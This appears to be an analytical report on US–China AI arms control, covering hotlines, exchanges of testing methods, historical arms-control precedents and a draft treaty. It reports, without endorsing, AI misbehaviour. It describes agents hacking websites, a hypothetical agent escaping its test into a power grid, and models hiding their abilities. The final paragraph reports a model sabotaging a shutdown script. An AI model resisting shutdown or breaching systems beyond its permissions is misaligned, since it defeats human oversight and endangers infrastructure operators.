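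The Shenzhen understanding is even less certain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it from the same interview. In one, people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first would cover each choice of target, while the second would let a general approve the start of a campaign and leave every later choice to software.

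VOA found neither version in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is therefore weaker than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, which appeared in both governments' accounts.

Nothing announced in 2026 limits the chips either country may own, the models it may train or how its military may use them. American chip restrictions do limit what Chinese companies can buy or rent, but the United States imposed them on its own.

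### The case for confidence-building measures

Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that people should judge these arrangements as confidence-building measures. They would look empty as arms control because they do not change the balance of power and have no means of enforcement. But the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid an unintended war, and better communication can help them do so even while they compete.

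She says that in spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over false intelligence that an AI system had produced. With a working channel, officials could ask about such a report before acting on it, though they would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

Cold War history gives her some grounds for optimism. In 2013, the United States and Russia extended the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had grown out of their hotline, to cover cyber incidents. Lonergan recounts in War on the Rocks that President Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. A channel built to reduce nuclear risks was therefore also useful for a danger its designers had not imagined. That flexibility is valuable for AI, because officials cannot list the likely incidents in advance.

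Lonergan also describes how such measures fail. Governments can easily leave voluntary arrangements, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Negotiating can also become an end in itself. She adds that some features of AI limit what confidence-building can achieve.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, also reviewed confidence-building measures for uncrewed ships and aircraft and concluded that successful ones have been rare. It sees more promise in measures that governments can verify and that extend existing safety rules at sea and in the air. For example, an uncrewed ship can keep its distance and send an agreed signal much as a crewed one does, and the other side can see whether it has done so. There are no comparable rules for AI agents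 on computer networks.

### A dedicated AI incidents hotline

In 2024, Ruhl proposed either a hotline for both civilian and military AI or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. The United States and China already had two publicly known hotlines, one between the capitals since 1998 and one between the armed forces since 2008.

Ruhl imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would then need to tell China that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In his other example, an AI system built in a third country starts gathering money on the world's stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. The US and China might have only minutes to act together, so they would need the hotline to coordinate their response as well as to prevent a misunderstanding.

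He would add an AI version of the 1971 agreement, with advance notice of major training runs and of new AI-enabled military systems. This part of the analogy is weaker because radar can detect an unannounced missile launch, but no sensor outside a data centre can show that a large training run has just begun. Honest notices would still be useful, but a rival could not easily tell when one was missing.

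The bigger practical worry is that nobody will answer the hotline. Ruhl writes that China has a history of ignoring crisis lines. In 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. But the military line apparently helped in 2020, when American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared an attack and General Mark Milley reassured his counterpart. China may therefore be more willing to talk when it fears an accident than when it wants to show anger. Ruhl sees this record as a reason to start using such lines regularly before a crisis.

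### An AI agent enters a foreign power grid

In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that a similar intrusion by agents into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

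Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes the test environment. It enters the network of a company that runs part of China's power grid. Chinese engineers see unfamiliar commands and trace them to servers rented in the United States. The trace doesn't show who sent the commands, because attackers often rent servers in other countries.

If the incident channel worked, the notice might give the time, the affected network, the addresses of the servers and a technical description of the intruding software. Before replying, American officials would have to find the company, and the company would have to find out what its agent had done. Suppose they answer some hours later with five claims:

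| American claim | What Chinese officials could confirm |
|---|---|
| The agent used these servers | Yes, by comparing the addresses with their own records |
| The company has stopped it | Partly. The traffic would end, but a copy could be dormant elsewhere |
| It took no data | Partly, if the grid company kept complete records of outgoing traffic |
| It escaped from a test | Only with the company's own records, which could be incomplete or forged |
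| No official ordered the intrusion | No |

The last claim matters most, and nobody can prove it. Even so, an early notice can make it more believable. Suppose Chinese analysts begin with a 20 per cent estimate that an intrusion of this kind is deliberate. They assume that after an accident the United States would send a warning before China noticed anything 80 per cent of the time. After ordering an attack, it would do so only 20 per cent of the time, because the warning would ruin the surprise. If an early warning arrives, their estimate that the intrusion was deliberate falls to about 6 per cent:

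(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06

An explanation that comes only after China has complained is worth much less, since a caught attacker would also claim an accident. If the United States would make that claim 95 per cent of the time after a real accident and 90 per cent of the time after an attack, the estimate hardly moves:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19

The percentages are invented, but they show why a duty to give notice quickly is more useful than a hotline. To meet that duty, each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such escapes within hours.

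Even a quick notice might come too late. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warn that a government may have only minutes to decide whether it is under attack (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Jiang adds that automated attacks and defences could escalate before people can intervene. He wants red lines around nuclear command systems and protection for energy, finance and healthcare, as well as a military hotline for AI incidents. If both countries kept their most capable agents away from such networks, an intrusion would be less likely, and officials would have fewer innocent explanations to consider when one occurred.

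### Exchanging testing methods

A testing exchange would begin with methods. Each side could explain how it measures whether a model can break into computers, help someone make a biological weapon or deceive its operators. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, also recommend comparing techniques for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Their proposal includes everyday faults, such as false statements and defective code, that concern companies in both countries regardless of the arms race.

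The two governments could then test the same model separately and compare their results. A model whose weights anyone can download would suit this, because neither side would have to reveal a secret one. Suppose American and Chinese testers each give it 200 hacking tasks. The Americans find that it completes 40 per cent, and the Chinese find 55 per cent. If the tasks are of similar difficulty, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 5 percentage points:

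√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049

The gap of 15 points is three times as large, so it is probably not due to chance. Perhaps the Chinese testers allowed more time or gave the model better tools. If the two teams found the cause, they would learn what each means by a score, which they would need to know before any agreement could refer to one.

The two countries could start the exchange with very different levels of openness. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI research cited by The Korea Times. But many of the best Chinese models can be downloaded, so American officials can test them without permission, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese officials cannot test the leading closed American models this way.

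Some tests are also dangerous to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen must contain some of the relevant knowledge, and a test of hacking skill shows which attacks its authors consider promising. Developers could also train a model on the questions to score well without making it safer. The two governments could keep the most sensitive questions secret and compare how they choose tasks, how long they let a model try, and how they look for signs that it is hiding its abilities.

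CISS names preventing criminals and terrorists from misusing AI as the most promising area for early cooperation, beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each government can improve its defences against these groups without having to trust what the other says about its military.

### What a hotline or a testing exchange would give later negotiators

An early agreement can help a later one by providing a measurable unit, a record of compliance or a working institution. A hotline mainly provides an institution. Its staff learn whom to call, how to translate technical terms and how long the other government takes to reply. Governments can later give the same staff new tasks.

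A duty to report incidents could also produce a record of compliance, which a promise of human control over nuclear weapons does not. Suppose China discovered ten intrusions by American AI agents in three years, and the United States had promptly reported eight of them. China would have a rough measure of American behaviour, although it would know nothing about intrusions that neither side had found. American officials could measure China's behaviour in the same way.

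Shared testing could provide a rough unit of measurement, such as an agreed score for hacking skill. This would be less reliable than a count of launchers, since test scores become outdated and developers can manipulate them. But it could help governments decide which models need safeguards, and would give them some practice in settling disputes over measurements.

These agreements could therefore supply small amounts of all three without counting chips, but they would not provide a way to check a limit. The US–Soviet hotline did not provide one either. The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit in 1960, three years before the hotline, and by the time of SALT I each superpower could count the other's silos from space. The early agreements kept the two governments talking while their engineers separately worked out how to do the counting. A US–China incident channel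 could do the same, but only if somebody is also developing ways to verify what data centres are doing.

### Whether the talks should lead to limits

Most American analysts who favour the dialogue want it to stay modest. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose using it to negotiate mutual concessions, and they would keep export controls and access to American models out of it. In their Brookings article, they say that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come up, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. The R Street Institute supports similar talks for now but fears that they will lead to binding limits.

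The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, argued that the governments should use their September meeting to discuss the harder subject of "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable models. Researchers have outlined some ways to do this, but the think tank argued that important groups may not take the idea seriously until Washington or Beijing calls it a priority or at least a possibility. It also argued that such an agreement would need mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

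That last point directly challenges the gradual approach. Building trust first makes sense if limits depend on trust, but if they depend on self-interest and verification, years of friendly exchanges about testing might bring limits no closer while the technical work goes undone. The nuclear record better supports the second view, since Washington and Moscow signed SALT I while they still deeply distrusted each other.

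MacCarthy and Schonander have the better argument about what Beijing would accept at present. A Chinese social media account linked to the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to The Korea Times. An American proposal to slow down, made while Washington is tightening its chip restrictions, would look like such an attempt. Washington doesn't seem ready to propose a slowdown either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump can approve the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead, but a leader with that confidence has little reason to accept a limit.

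The two governments could still ask engineers to study how to verify a limit, without committing to one, as they did with seismologists before the complete test ban. A similar group on AI would give the Center for American Progress some of the preparation it wants without requiring either president to promise a slowdown. R Street would probably object even to such a study, since a working method of verification would remove one of the main arguments against binding limits.

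## How other hard-to-verify weapons fared: naval, chemical, biological and cyber

If AI's properties determine how far arms control can go, agreements on other weapons with those properties should have stalled too. Governments have tried to control warships, chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyber operations, each in more than one step. These cases run from warships, which are easy to count, to cyber weapons, which are only code, so they cover much of the range between a missile and an AI model.

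### Warships: easy to count, hard to keep limited

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It capped total battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, so Britain and the United States could eventually keep 15 ships of that size each, and Japan nine.

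The treaty did not provide for verification. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest that governments may have expected to observe the construction of such large ships for themselves. The limits at first led the navies to scrap or cancel dozens of battleships, some of them half built. Competition then moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could have. A conference in 1927 failed to close this gap. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed it for the three largest navies by limiting the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Negotiators had taken total tonnage, a unit that worked for battleships, and applied it to smaller ships, much as SALT II counted launchers, the unit used in SALT I.

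The second treaty lasted barely six years, and naval limits lasted 14 years in all. Japan, which had long resented its smaller share, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement with an "escalator clause" that let them raise the limits if Japan stayed out.

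Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the naval treaties' tonnage limit by more than a thousand tons, and foreign observers could not establish this just by looking at them. But this cheating did not end the treaties. Japan left them openly because its leaders wanted a bigger navy than the treaties allowed. The R Street Institute treats Japan's departure as a warning that limits hold back the states that obey them. However, the United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed, and Congress authorised the rest only in 1934.

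### Chemical weapons: from a ban on use to a ban with inspectors

In 1899, European governments banned the use of projectiles to deliver poison gas, but not other methods. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that a canister was not a projectile. Both sides were soon firing gas shells despite the ban.

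The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Countries could still make and store both, and the protocol provided for no inspections. Many governments also declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Yet the main powers hardly used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, although Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Japan used some gas against China, which had none. Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust but never used gas against a power that could retaliate in kind.

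Scharre and Lamberth explain this restraint by comparing gas with bombing. Britain and Germany also tried at first to avoid bombing each other's cities, but their rules allowed attacks on military targets nearby. In August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler began the Blitz. "No gas" was a much simpler rule, and an army was unlikely to break it by accident. Generals also knew from the First World War that gas would bring retaliation without winning many battles.

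The ban on use therefore worked mainly through fear of reprisal, and it did not protect people who could not retaliate. Iraq used gas extensively in its war with Iran in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish population. Those attacks made other governments more willing to ban the weapons themselves. In 1987 the Soviet Union also dropped its old objection to intrusive inspections. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and countries began signing it in January 1993. It bans developing, producing and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and requires members to destroy any they have. It entered into force in 1997, with an inspectorate in The Hague called the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

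### How inspectors check a chemical industry

Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make plastics, inks and pesticides, so the Chemical Weapons Convention could not ban them outright. Instead, it counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose. A newly invented poison is therefore illegal as a weapon from the start, even if governments do not yet know about it.

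Purpose alone would give inspectors little to check. The convention therefore also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them:

| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Hardly any | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
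| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in some inks and in mustard gas | Moderate | Plants declare what they make, process or consume above a threshold, which is one tonne a year for thiodiglycol |
| 3 | Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, used in making plastics | Very large | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit those above 200 |

A company reports its plant's figures to its own government, which passes them to the OPCW. Inspectors later visit the plant, compare the declaration with purchase and production records, and look for equipment that does not suit the declared product. They may also take samples. Suppose an ink factory received 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year, put 40 into its products and has five left in its tanks. The missing five tonnes need an explanation, because they are five times the threshold for declaring the chemical.

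Companies feared for their trade secrets, so the rules let them cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with the convention. Inspectors can also run their chemical analyser in a mode that reports only substances relevant to the treaty. Daley wants a similar filter for data centres, but that would be harder to build. A banned chemical has a fixed structure that an instrument can recognise, whereas a prohibited training run may differ from a permitted one only in size or purpose.

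Inspectors make about 240 industrial visits in a normal year, while nearly 5,000 sites are open to inspection. They visit the most dangerous types of plant more often, but many ordinary factories can expect to wait decades for a visit. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. No government used this right in the convention's first 25 years, partly because an inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed the government that requested it.

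Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed all of them, though this took longer than planned. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

Cheating happened mostly outside the declared stocks. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which is on none of the schedules because so many industries need it. In March 2018, six months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, someone used a nerve agent of the Soviet-developed Novichok family to poison a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Members added that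 family to the schedules only in 2019.

These cases show that inspectors are good at confirming that a country has destroyed thousands of tonnes and that a large factory is not making more, but they cannot rule out a few hidden kilograms. This was acceptable to the great powers because a few kilograms would hardly affect a war between them.

### Biological weapons: a ban that nobody could check

Governments once discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In the late 1960s Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because armies had hardly used them and a ban looked easier to agree on. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, without waiting for a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and storage of germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work on vaccines and other defences.

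The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government had opposed inspections, and it took advantage of their absence to build a second, larger biological weapons programme while it was signing the convention. Part of the programme was inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

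In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them. The best evidence came from a senior Biopreparat scientist, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and from President Yeltsin, who admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years without settling whether the programme had ended.

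From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add verification. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories, accepted occasional visits and allowed investigations of suspicious outbreaks. In July 2001 the United States announced in Geneva that it would not support the protocol. It argued that the visits would miss a determined cheat but could expose the secrets of drug companies and of American work on defences against germs. This was a clear example of the transparency–security trade-off. The talks ended without a protocol.

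Biological weapons are harder to verify than chemical ones, largely because small amounts matter. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of ingredients, which leave traces in purchase records. Bacteria that double every half hour multiply about a billionfold in 15 hours, so a laboratory can destroy its stock before an inspection and grow another from a single vial. Comparing what the laboratory buys with what it produces would reveal little. AI model weights present a similar problem, since a developer who keeps one hidden copy can make more.

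Even so, the biological convention may have helped with the chemical one. Its Article IX committed members to keep negotiating a chemical ban, which they completed two decades later with the inspections that the biological ban lacked. A treaty without verification therefore did not prevent a much stricter one on a related weapon. But the biological convention offered no model for the inspections, which could rely on chemical tonnages and records that had no equivalent in biology.

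### Cyber operations: promises about behaviour

Cyber weapons resemble AI most closely. They are software, and attackers and defenders use the same skills. Showing a weapon to an inspector may also make it useless, because the target can then fix the flaw it exploits. Governments have therefore agreed on channels of communication and rules of behaviour, but not on limits to the weapons themselves.

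In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin announced their countries' first arrangement for managing cyber incidents. The two governments agreed to communicate about incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, set up a phone line between senior officials, and exchange technical information about malicious software. The wider cyber talks broke down after Russia seized Crimea the following year. Obama still used one of these channels in 2016 to warn Russia about its interference in the American election, but the warning did not stop the interference.

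In July 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations on 11 voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure by cyber means in breach of international law. The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms that December. That month hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denied responsibility.

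In September 2015, three months before that endorsement, China made a narrower promise when Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying on governments. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It counted about 60 intrusions by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016.

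Pressure may have reduced Chinese hacking as much as the agreement did. The fall began in 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. By then the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking and prepared sanctions, while Xi was reorganising his armed forces and attacking corruption in them. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise, which China denied.

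The commitment was at least partly checkable, because the victims were American companies that could look for intruders in their own networks. It was harder for them to show where the stolen files went. The commitment allowed China to steal an engine design for its air force but not for a Chinese manufacturer, so compliance depended on a purpose that outsiders could rarely prove.

All UN members later endorsed the 2015 cyber norms, governments created a worldwide directory of contact points, and in 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum. More than a decade of small steps has brought in more countries and improved communication, but there is still no limit on what any country may develop and no agreed way of deciding who carried out an attack.

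### The four cases and AI compared

The table rates each technology on the four properties that critics consider decisive. The ratings are simplified judgements, and each technology changed over time.

| Technology | Can outsiders count it? | Can they separate it from civilian use? | Does it change slowly enough for a treaty? | Can they check compliance? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, since ships took years to build | Mostly, without inspectors | Limits in 1922, wider limits in 1930, collapse in 1936 |
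| Chemical weapons | Large stocks, yes | Only with inspections | Yes, with updated lists | Large violations, mostly | Ban on use in 1925, verified ban from 1997, some serious violations |
| Biological weapons | No | Rarely | No, especially since genetic engineering | Rarely | Ban in 1972, huge secret violation, no verification |
| Cyber operations | No | Rarely | No | Sometimes, from the victim's side | Channels and voluntary norms, no limits on weapons |
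| AI | Chips, partly; models, no | Rarely | Chips, perhaps; models, no | Large training runs, perhaps; most uses, no | Dialogue and an incident channel so far |

The biological and cyber cases fit the critics' argument well, because both technologies have nearly all the properties that critics find in AI and agreements on them have not produced verified limits. The chemical case is evidence against the claim that dual use alone prevents such limits. Chemicals are used throughout the civilian economy, but inspectors can still check the parts that matter most, because a useful arsenal is bulky and modern armies have little use for nerve agents except as weapons. Inspecting a civilian site such as an ink factory also reveals hardly anything about a country's other forces.

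A countable unit does not guarantee that an arms treaty will last. Japan left the naval treaties even though tonnage was at least as clear a measure as any that AI negotiators are likely to find. Nor does restraint strictly require a unit, since armies observed the 1925 ban on gas without counting anything. But the chemical convention, the only one of these agreements with its own inspectors, gives them quantities to check. The cases therefore support a narrower claim than the critics make, which is that states without a countable unit can still restrain themselves but will find verified limits very hard to reach.

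Different parts of AI would belong in different rows. A training run on tens of thousands of chips is like a chemical plant in that it needs large amounts of a physical input that a few suppliers make. A finished model is closer to a vial of bacteria or a piece of malware.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of technology from those of politics. The clearest comparison is between the chemical and biological negotiations, which involved many of the same governments in the same city, but the political conditions differed too. Diplomats finished the chemical treaty in 1992, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good, and the American chemical industry supported it. The biological protocol reached its final stage in 2001, under a new American administration that was sceptical of treaties and left the ABM Treaty the next year. A ban on biological weapons was harder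 to verify, but a different administration might have accepted the protocol as better than nothing.

### What wider surveys of arms control found

Scharre and Lamberth examined more than 40 attempts at arms control, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In their account, whether states want restraint depends above all on a weapon's military value, which governments weigh against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Whether restraint is practical depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it, whether others can see that they do, and how many countries have to take part.

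Comparing nuclear and chemical weapons shows how much a weapon's military value affects whether states will ban it. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but of the two, only chemical weapons are subject to a general ban that the great powers accept. This weakens the chemical convention as a precedent for AI, because states gave up weapons that had disappointed their generals, whereas many armed forces expect AI to be decisive. Even if the technical problem of verification were solved, there might be no government willing to admit inspectors.

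Simple prohibitions did better in wartime than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. Of the three measures in the survey that only regulated a weapon's use, those on submarines and land mines failed, and the one on incendiary weapons had mixed results. Banning all military AI would be as impractical today as banning industrialisation from armies would have been in the nineteenth century, so any rule has to pick out particular systems. Scharre and Lamberth suggest defining those systems by features that outsiders can see. Governments worried about autonomous swarms, for example, could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run.

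Whether an agreement was legally binding made almost no difference. Fear that others would respond in kind mattered much more, which fits the history of gas. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations nearly always led to violations by the other. This reciprocity requires each side to notice what the other does, so a state cannot respond to a secret change in a rival's targeting software if it never learns of it.

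The survey rates the biological convention as generally successful with some exceptions, although one of those exceptions was among the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The rating is reasonable if success means that most states gave up biological weapons, but it gives less support to the idea that rivals can trust each other without verification. The survey also rates SALT I, SALT II and the later strategic treaties together as successful, though SALT II never entered into force.

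Vaynman gives more weight to politics. Using her Adversarial Agreements Dataset, she extends her explanation of the INF Treaty to arms control in general. She argues that political upheaval in a rival state can lead to an agreement in two ways. If the states used to trust each other, they may hedge by writing down an informal understanding and adding light monitoring. If they expected each other to cheat, they may risk an agreement, but only with strong inspections.

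A simple example shows why the second group needs inspectors. Suppose a state gains 10 from an agreement if its rival is honest and loses 20 if the rival cheats successfully. Inspections cost 2 and prevent four-fifths of the loss from cheating. Compared with having no agreement, the state can expect:

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Agreement without inspections | Agreement with inspections |
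|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6.6 |
| 50% | −5 | 1 |
| 90% | −17 | −4.6 |

A state that is 90 per cent sure of being cheated should refuse an agreement, with or without inspections. If events in the rival's capital lower that estimate to 50 per cent, an agreement becomes worthwhile, but only with inspections. At 10 per cent, the drawbacks of inspections slightly outweigh their benefits.

This pattern fits the chemical convention fairly well. The Soviet Union was changing quickly when the negotiators made their main progress, and they produced a treaty with intrusive inspections. The pattern fits the biological protocol less well, since Russian politics was just as unsettled in the 1990s and no verified agreement followed. One reason may be that nobody could offer inspections that would prevent close to four-fifths of the harm. If inspections in the example prevented only a fifth of it, the agreement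 would be worth −5 at even odds, the same as with no inspectors. A political opening between the United States and China might therefore produce very little if it came before engineers had a working verification method.

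## What to do if small agreements do not lead to limits

Suppose the US–China incident channel works well and the two governments exchange testing methods for several years, but neither accepts a limit on what it may build. People who expect this disagree about what to do. Some would go straight to one comprehensive treaty, while others would stop negotiating and keep advanced chips away from China. Some want each country to regulate its own companies, and some want engineers to work out how to verify a limit before diplomats discuss one.

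### One comprehensive agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe developers do not know how to make such a system safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades.

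A strong argument against waiting is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments that planned to halt AI development later might act too late. Once a dangerous model existed, they would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. Meanwhile, chips would spread to more places, and governments might build secret data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint US–China pause that left out other countries would probably last a couple of years.

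The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit developers have already passed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times that much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would also check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. People could keep using older models, but developers could give them no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

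The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers achieve more within these limits. The restrictions cover research into making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, training it across scattered sites, and designing better AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

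Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared buildings, where inspectors could monitor their use. American and Chinese officials would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing scientists, tracking where former AI researchers work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. The roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies are few enough to watch, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

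If a country broke the rules, the others would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The same measures would apply to countries outside the treaty. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

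This system is weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus and must approve every short-notice inspection of a suspected site. As the draft stands, either country could therefore veto an inspection of itself. The other would still have its intelligence agencies, but if they found a violation, its last resort would be to attack a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

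The draft rejects the premise that AI has nothing to count, and relies on counting chips. It largely avoids the dual-use problem by banning large training runs whatever their purpose, though its exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars would bring some of that problem back. It addresses the speed of AI through its ban on research, which creates a new verification problem. Outsiders would find it about as hard to tell whether a scientist was working on a forbidden idea as to tell whether an officer was really making a launch decision.

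The most obvious objection is that no government would sign. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist, but they expect that leaders who understood the danger would want a treaty, and they think a draft should be ready. Better inspection tools would not settle this disagreement, because a government that put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might find the treaty too burdensome even if every clause could be verified.

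Scher and colleagues also allow for phases, and an appendix describes a six-stage path that they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The path begins with a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which would build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. Secure communication channels, confidential yearly reports and advance notice of large training runs come next. Negotiations over limits begin only in the third stage.

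They give no dates for these stages, although they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the first two stages took five years, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would then need about 4×10^21. A developer could reach it without asking anyone's permission, unless negotiators had lowered both limits.

### Denying China advanced chips

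Dodge and Hochberg would use export controls instead of a treaty because export controls do not depend on Chinese compliance. Their strongest argument is that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. An equal limit would then restrain only the American side. China is also behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so slowing American industry would help it catch up.

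They add that after the First World War, the other powers knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective to stop it. Better verification cannot save an agreement if governments will not act on what they learn. This is a fair warning about AI treaties, but export controls fail in the same way if governments do not enforce them.

Dodge and Hochberg accept all four premises and treat them as reasons not to negotiate. But their policy works only if the first premise is partly false, which conflicts with their claim that nobody can inspect or cap computing time. The conflict is greatest where they want to control cloud access and "the chips already in the wild." To do that, American officials would have to find chips in other countries and learn who was renting them, which is much of what treaty inspectors would do.

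They concede that current controls leak. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating to suppliers the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that also favours tighter controls, estimates that America's advantage over China is 50 to 100 times in producing AI computing power, but only about ten times in access to it. China narrows the gap through approved purchases, smuggling, chips that foreign factories make for front companies, and cloud services. The White House has asserted that the developers of Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, trained it on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

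IFP puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months. If the United States closed the gaps and also stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. But it reports that the compute needed to train a given model may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a hundredth of America's computing power could train an equally capable model two years later, even if it bought no more chips. Denial can therefore hold a rival back only temporarily.

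It also does nothing about accidents at American companies. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible, even though they describe a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown.

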